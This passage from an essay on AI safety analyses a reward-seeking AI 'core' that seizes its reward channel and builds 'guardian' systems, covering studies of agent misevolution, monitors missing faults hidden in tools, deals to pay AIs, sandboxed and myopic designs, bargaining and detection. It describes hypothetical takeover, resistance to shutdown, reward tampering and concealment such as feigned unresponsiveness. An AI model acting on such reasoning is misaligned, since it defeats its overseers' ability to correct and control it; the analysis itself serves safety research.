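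Learning from experience is harder to correct. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues let a coding agent save lessons from its past work over three rounds, without changing the underlying model. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another example, a customer-service agent noticed that refunds earned good feedback and began offering them to people who hadn't asked. Both agents took lessons that had worked in one situation and applied them in another, though nobody had tampered with their memories.

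*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with identical assistants that couldn't. The self-rewriting assistants completed 47.2% of the later tasks, against 35.7% for the others. But they also failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the others failed none. The researchers had searched for sequences that would produce this contrast, so 43.9% isn't an estimate of how often such failures happen. Across all the candidate tasks in the search, the failure rates were about 32% for the self-rewriting assistants and 24% for the others.

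In the final tests, changes to tools caused the most trouble. One assistant, for example, wrote a tool that removed private details only if the user asked. A monitor that read the assistants' reasoning stopped about 89% of harmful outputs caused by changes to memory, but only 55% of those caused by changes to tools, because the reasoning could look harmless while the fault was inside the tool. Guardians that checked one another's plans could miss such a fault unless they also inspected everything the plans relied on.

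*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tests the part of Mallen's argument about how misalignment spreads. Researchers gave one agent a harmful goal and checked whether a later, well-behaved agent picked it up through saved notes and acted on it. This happened in 71% of runs with no defence, in 34% when another model checked the notes, and in 11% when the agents had no memory tool and used ordinary files instead. It never happened when the first agent didn't have the goal. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the study shows that a goal can spread but not how often one would arise.

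The OpenAI agents that built an unauthorised message board are a less controlled example. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) reports that one early agent posted useful findings together with a mistaken idea of how its task would be scored, and later agents accepted both. The agents' descriptions of their mission also began to diverge. The paper interprets this as a form of cultural evolution, though the incident reports don't suggest that any agent made a full copy of itself.

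None of these agents had worked as a guardian for centuries, and their goals came mostly from written instructions. A guardian that got its goal from training might drift less, or it might drift in ways that a written reminder couldn't fix.

### What drift would do to the core

A drifted guardian might neglect the core. If a copying error changed its risk limit from 0.1% to 1.1% a year, and it only just met that limit, the reward would last about 91 years on average instead of 1,000, while the guardian believed it was doing its job. A guardian that had come to value land for its own sake might keep postponing repairs to the cooling system until the core overheated.

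Or the guardians might keep the core as a formality, as some countries keep a monarch who no longer governs. This could take up very little of their resources. In the selection example, the faithful guardians grow about 1.5 trillion times larger before the variant catches up with them, so a data centre that once took up all their resources would then need less than a trillionth of what they have. A leftover rule, or a slight remaining concern for the core, could be enough to keep the power on, and the core would be no worse off.

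Guardians that no longer cared about the core would weigh the value of its site, electricity and materials against the difficulty of taking them. They would have a stronger motive to dismantle the core if it could still wake up and order them back to their original task. They might then disable it for the same reason it once wanted to disarm anyone who could switch it off. Giving up its authority would make the core less of a threat to them, but it could then no longer correct a guardian that had merely forgotten to fix the cooling.

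## Whether a passive AI makes everyone else safer

A core that only receives reward does not take land or attack anyone. People living near the data centre might well prefer it to an AI with plans for the rest of the city. Whether they would be safer depends on which systems the core left running when it stopped acting, and on what other people did next.

### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

In 2019, a contributor to an online discussion built a proposal on Bach's joke that no superintelligent AI would bother with anything harder than hacking its reward. As an AI is trained toward superintelligence, hacking the reward may at some point become easier than learning anything more. An AI that found the hack would stop improving, so an easily hacked reward would act as a safeguard. Researchers who made rewards harder to hack might be removing that safeguard. The contributor suggested, with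 less confidence, that moderate progress in AI safety could therefore be more dangerous than very little.

Critics replied that an AI that cared about future reward would still have to defend it, and that developers would soon replace one that didn't care. Developers want AIs that do useful work, so if one collected reward and ignored its tasks, they would turn it off, close the loophole and train another. One participant expected the next attempt within a few weeks, unless the first AI's failure was spectacular enough to frighten people into stopping.

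Another participant asked why the AI would tamper only with its reward, when it could also edit its forecasts to predict certain survival. That would be much easier than arranging to survive. But the AI would judge the edit using its current forecasts, which would still predict that the reward would end when somebody shut it down.

*Wireheading as containment*, a later attempt to revive the idea, looks for a way to remove the AI's concern for the future. An AI that couldn't represent a next moment couldn't plan or protect itself. The post concedes that no known hardware would produce this state, and that an AI stuck in a loop of high reward would have something very valuable to protect. Making each moment feel longer would be worse, because if one tick of the clock seemed like a thousand years of reward, the AI would have even more reason to secure the next tick.

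Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, examines a related design, in which the AI's main goal is to be switched off. The AI runs inside a sandbox, a restricted software environment, with an off button just outside it and a much stronger sandbox around both. If the AI can escape the inner sandbox, it presses the button. If it can't, it works on a second, useful goal. Conitzer lists what a proof of safety would need:

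- for every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox
- developers test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger
- that AI presses the button immediately
- developers then stop building stronger AIs.

A hackable reward would make people safer only under similar conditions. The AI would have to learn to hack its reward before it could build a dangerous guardian, and people would have to treat this as a warning. Conitzer doubts they would, and expects some developers to respond by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. Conitzer also worries that an AI that wants to be off might first start other powerful AIs to make sure it really had been switched off, and that these could remain as guardians.

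A sudden stop could also do harm. In one of Conitzer's scenarios, people come to depend on an AI for their survival, and years later it works out how to switch itself off. The same could happen if the core had been running a city's water supply before it took over its reward.

### Paying the AI to cooperate

People could instead give a reward-seeking AI its reward before it tries to take it. If the AI's goal is for a grader to record a 1, this takes almost no resources. If its goal is a training update based on a reward of 1, developers can carry out the update and leave it out of the model they deploy.

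In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Mallen explains how such a deal might work. Developers first have to find out how large the AI's reward should be. They offer it a choice between a guaranteed reward and a lottery with a 99% chance of whatever easily provided thing it wants most and a neutral outcome otherwise. They adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI has no preference between the two. The AI then gets this reward for every task unless they catch it undermining their control. A small bonus for good work gives it a reason to keep trying.

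If the neutral outcome counts as 0 and the best cheap outcome as 1, the payment is worth 0.99. Let q be the probability, in the AI's view, that the developers will pay, and p the probability that it could seize control and take the best outcome for itself. It gains by trying only if

p > 0.99 × q

An AI that is 95% sure of being paid would need about a 94% chance of success, while one that is only 50% sure would need about 50%. The developers' credibility therefore matters far more than the last few per cent of the payment.

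Mallen recommends that developers build this credibility by giving the AI what they promised every time, including during the experiments that determine how much to offer. But developers control much of what an AI sees, so it could suspect them of faking their good record. It might also expect them to stop keeping their promises once they no longer needed its trust. Mallen therefore suggests that they set up systems to make their promises more binding.

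Finding out what an AI wants may be harder than providing it. When Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, offering charitable donations among other things, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. The denial could be true, or the model could have expected its developers to disapprove of such preferences.

The deal also does nothing about ambitious goals. Mallen imagines an AI with 90% easily satisfied motives and 10% ambitious ones. Once the developers have satisfied the easy motives, the ambitious ones might drive most of its behavior, although it would still risk losing what the deal gives it if they caught it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes preparing for a deal during training. Developers would shape any reward-seeking into a mild form that they could easily satisfy.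 Ideally, the AI would also believe their descriptions of its reward and ignore offers from anyone else.

If a deal works, the AI has little reason to build a guardian, because its developers are already protecting its reward. The core in the data centre has already taken its reward channel by force, so people would have to offer it something better than control of that channel.

### When force is more reliable than a promise

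Mallen doesn't expect such deals to hold once AIs become far more capable than people. A reward-seeker might then take over because this was the surest way to get what it wanted, even if people were willing to provide it. Mallen calls this outcome enforcement. As an AI becomes more capable, p rises towards 1, but q depends on people, who may elect a new government, go bankrupt or build a more powerful AI that needs the same computers.

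The length of the promise makes a big difference. If there is a 99% chance each year that people keep paying, an AI that cares about one day faces a risk of only about 0.003%. An AI that wants a hundred unbroken years has about a 37% chance of getting them. If seizing control would secure the whole century, it should try as soon as its chance of success exceeded 37%, however generous the payments were. (The 99% is invented, but few human institutions have kept a promise for centuries.)

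Mallen has some doubts about how far this would go. An AI that cares only about its current episode has a modest aim, and taking over the world would be a strange way to achieve it. By the time AIs are able to take over, they might also have drifted towards more ambitious motives.

Developers can make takeover less attractive by keeping tasks small. In Redwood Research's analysis of fitness-seekers, Mallen contrasts an AI asked to advance the frontier of AI with several selfish AIs that each improve one part of training on a small budget. An AI with a short, narrow task has less time and fewer means to organise a takeover, though a group of selfish AIs may do worse work because they cooperate badly.

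### A sealed room and a short episode

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter took this approach much further in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They describe Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which tries to maximize only its reward in the current episode and runs in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens and gives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

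Suppose that after step six of a ten-step episode, BoMAI persuades the operator to go out and start a helper program that will guard its reward. The computer records a 0 for steps seven to ten before the door opens, so all ten rewards are already fixed when the helper starts running, and it has nothing left to guard. BoMAI has lost up to four points of reward and gained nothing. Waiting until the end of the episode would avoid the loss, but the helper would still start too late. An AI with internet access doesn't face this barrier, because a helper can start work while rewards are still coming in.

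Cohen and his co-authors point out a weakness in this argument. The computer stores past rewards in its memory, and somebody could change them later. BoMAI might believe that its real reward is whatever number the memory holds. If nobody has tampered with the computer, this belief fits BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does. Acting on it, BoMAI could trick the operator into starting an outside process that would eventually rewrite the memory.

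Their solution is to make BoMAI favour explanations that need little working memory to predict what happens during an episode. An explanation that needs ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells cut the weight to about a thousandth. An explanation in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of the outside world during the episode, so it should need more cells than one that covers only the room. The researchers prove that as β gets closer to 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless explanations approaches 1.

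The proof assumes that any harmful explanation that predicts accurately enough needs more memory than the true one. The finding that successful game-playing agents used more memory in larger environments modestly supports this. The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, and that the true explanation is among those BoMAI considers. Meeting that last condition requires so many explanations that no real computer could run the design.

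The guarantee also holds only eventually. For the early period, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* argues informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door stops its reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The paper also considers whether BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause harm outside unless it received a high reward. The operator could make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving the room, but would then give up whatever useful answer they had come for.

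The design could keep an AI from wanting a guardian, but it can't restrain the core, which has already escaped its operators' control and cares about reward far into the future.

### Rewards of only 0 or 1

Another online proposal leaves the AI in contact with the world but changes which rewards it values. Threatening an ordinary reward-seeker with a large punishment may not work, because an AI that controlled its own reward could write down a number large enough to outweigh any punishment. The proposal is for an AI that values only 0 and 1, and treats every other number as 0:

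R′ = R if R is 0 or 1, and R′ = 0 otherwise

A reward of a billion is then worth nothing. The AI gains by seizing control only if

P(reward = 1 if it seizes control) > P(reward = 1 if it doesn't)

People could try to make an AI more likely to get its reward by cooperating than by seizing control. For example, if they wrongly accuse a cooperative AI 3% of the time and give it a reward of 0, it still has a 97% chance of a reward of 1. If they catch 95% of attempts to seize control, an AI that tries has only a 5% chance of getting that reward.

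False accusations make cooperation less attractive, so the proposal suggests rolling a die after each accusation and punishing the AI only on a six. A cooperative AI would then get its reward of 1 about 99.5% of the time. But an AI that tried to seize control would get it about 84% of the time, because a guilty AI is also punished only on a six. If accusations are the only danger, the die divides both risks by six and doesn't change which is larger. Once the AI can hide well enough that people catch only 2% of attempts, seizing control is the better choice with or without the die. The proposal concludes that the scheme probably isn't safe, partly because a superintelligent AI might take over within milliseconds.

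Limiting the size of a reward doesn't remove the reason to tamper with it. The agents studied by Metoyer reset their needs even though they could never get more relief in an episode than the needs they started with. Like the core, an AI whose reward is either 0 or 1 can still have a reason to make a 1 more certain. If its chance of a 1 is 99.9%, a guardian that raised the chance to 99.99% would be worth having.

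A stream of binary rewards would also give the AI the same reason as the core to make itself last. A single reward at noon tomorrow would be safer, since the AI would have no use for protection after noon. But it would have no reason to give its guardian an end date, so it might tell the guardian to keep the reward safe without saying when to stop.

### Whom outsiders would be dealing with

The table applies these arguments to different combinations of core and guardian. Its entries are inferences, since nobody appears to have compared the cases directly. A guardian is bounded if its mandate lets it stop at some level of safety, and open-ended if it always has a reason to do more. A guardian is faithful if it still follows its mandate.

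| Core | Guardian | What outsiders face | Whom they could bargain with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | None | Tampering, and perhaps some damage, until the episode ends | The core, for a cheap reward now |
| Short-sighted | Bounded, faithful | A modest guard that may stay on after the episode | The core at first, then the guardian |
| Short-sighted | Open-ended, faithful | A system that keeps expanding after its builder has stopped caring | The core, which might recall it for a reward today, then the guardian |
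| Short-sighted | Drifting, of either kind | A leftover system with aims that nobody chose | The guardian, if they can find out what it wants |
| Far-sighted | None | An AI that is quiet until something threatens it | The core, if they can make a lasting promise |
| Far-sighted | Bounded, faithful | A neighbour that defends one building | The guardian, which might accept a safer power supply |
| Far-sighted | Bounded, drifting | A neighbour whose limits may change | The guardian, but its successors may ignore the deal |
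| Far-sighted | Open-ended, faithful | A rival for energy that may attack first | The guardian, while people can still help or harm the core |
| Far-sighted | Open-ended, drifting | A growing power with unknown aims | The guardians, if anyone; the core may have no authority over them |

A short-sighted core isn't always safer. If its episode ends at five o'clock, it might build the first guardian that works and never consider what that guardian will do at six. A far-sighted core would care whether its guardian started an unnecessary war. But before five, people could more easily persuade the short-sighted core to give up its guardian, because it would accept a sufficiently certain reward that afternoon in exchange.

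Outsiders probably do best when a far-sighted core has a bounded, faithful guardian. If the guardian must keep the yearly risk below 0.1%, a city could offer it a second power line and promise to leave the building alone if the guardian gives up the local substation. Both sides would gain, as long as each could check what the other was doing.

People may also need a credible threat. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that cares nothing for people and wants zinc that they own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. People can punish theft, but doing so also harms them, so the threat is credible only when that harm is less than what they would otherwise suffer. While that condition holds, the AI does better by trading.

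Suppose, using invented figures, that losing the substation would cost the city $5 billion and cutting off the data centre would cost it $2 billion. The guardian should then expect the city to cut off the data centre, so it has a reason to negotiate. If the guardian later gains the power to black out three more cities in retaliation, cutting off the data centre might cost $20 billion, and the city's threat to do so would no longer be credible. People would have been better off making the deal earlier, though the guardian might break it once it was strong enough.

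*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) identifies the same problem in a model of bargaining. Let θ measure how well the AI can do without people, and let x_h represent people's baseline. Exchange can leave people better off than their baseline only while

θ < 1 − x_h

If x_h is 0.2, people can no longer gain from exchange once θ reaches 0.8. Below that value, the outcome depends on how much bargaining power the AI has. A guardian that built its own solar farms and chip factories would raise θ, so its offers could get worse even if its mandate never changed.

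The model also shows why a peaceful arrangement might not satisfy everyone. People who value being able to correct the AI end up above their baseline only if the AI cares about them enough to accept correction. A faithful guardian cares about the core's reward and would resist any correction that threatened it.

### Removing the core

If engineers got past the guardians and destroyed the core, the guardians might not stop. A participant in the 2019 discussion imagined an AI that wants electric current to flow through one of its own wires. It writes a second AI with the same goal, then burns itself out. The second AI digs the ruined circuit boards out of the rubbish and uses everything it can get to power and protect them.

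A faithful guardian might respond the same way if it thought it could repair the core or restore it from a backup. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of success could justify using all its resources, because it has no other goal. If the engineers had only switched the core off, the guardian would have a much better chance of restoring it, and so a stronger reason to retake the building.

If the reward could not be restored, a guardian's response would depend on its instructions. One told to minimise the risk of losing the reward might have nothing left to do, while one told to repel attacks on the building might go on defending it even in ruins. Guardians whose goals had drifted might barely change their behaviour after the loss. To stop all of them, people would have to disable the guardians and any system that could build more.

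Destroying the core first could make this harder. While the core exists, faithful guardians will put protecting it above everything else, so people who can reach its power switch can bargain with them. Those people lose this advantage if they shut the core down permanently, and they may also lose the only system whose recall order the guardians would obey. An outsider facing faithful guardians might therefore prefer to capture the core and keep it running.

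The threat works only if people can reach the core, which gives the guardian a reason to hide it, move it or make copies. If the guardian values a copy's reward as much as the original's, destroying the building that holds one of them achieves little.

### Would anyone notice?

Reward-seekers may be easy to spot at first. Mallen points out that an AI that cares only about its current episode can't wait years for a better opportunity, so it may cheat openly when a task is going badly, which gives developers evidence that something is wrong. But if they train the AI to stop the behaviour they can see, they may end up with one that hides its cheating or waits for a better opportunity.

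A deal could also leave researchers with fewer real cases of misbehavior to study and to show people who doubt the danger, because an AI that gets what it wants has less reason to misbehave. Mallen also warns that developers might get used to harmless quirks and dismiss a serious warning sign as another quirk.

A far-sighted AI could be harder to catch. Bengio and colleagues suggest that tampering after a takeover might bring so much reward that the AI would care little about earning reward beforehand, except to avoid suspicion.

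Once the core is inactive, it could look like a crashed machine. *Wireheading as containment* proposes treating an AI's failure to respond to a sequence of inputs as evidence that it has become harmless, because an AI faking unresponsiveness would still have to process the inputs. But the core could be truly unresponsive and pass the test while a guardian on a rented server buys the land around its building. A guardian could also answer emails in the core's name, so that nobody thinks to run the test.

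Investigators would therefore learn little about the danger by examining the core. They would learn more from the payments it made, the servers it rented and the programs it started in the weeks before it became passive.
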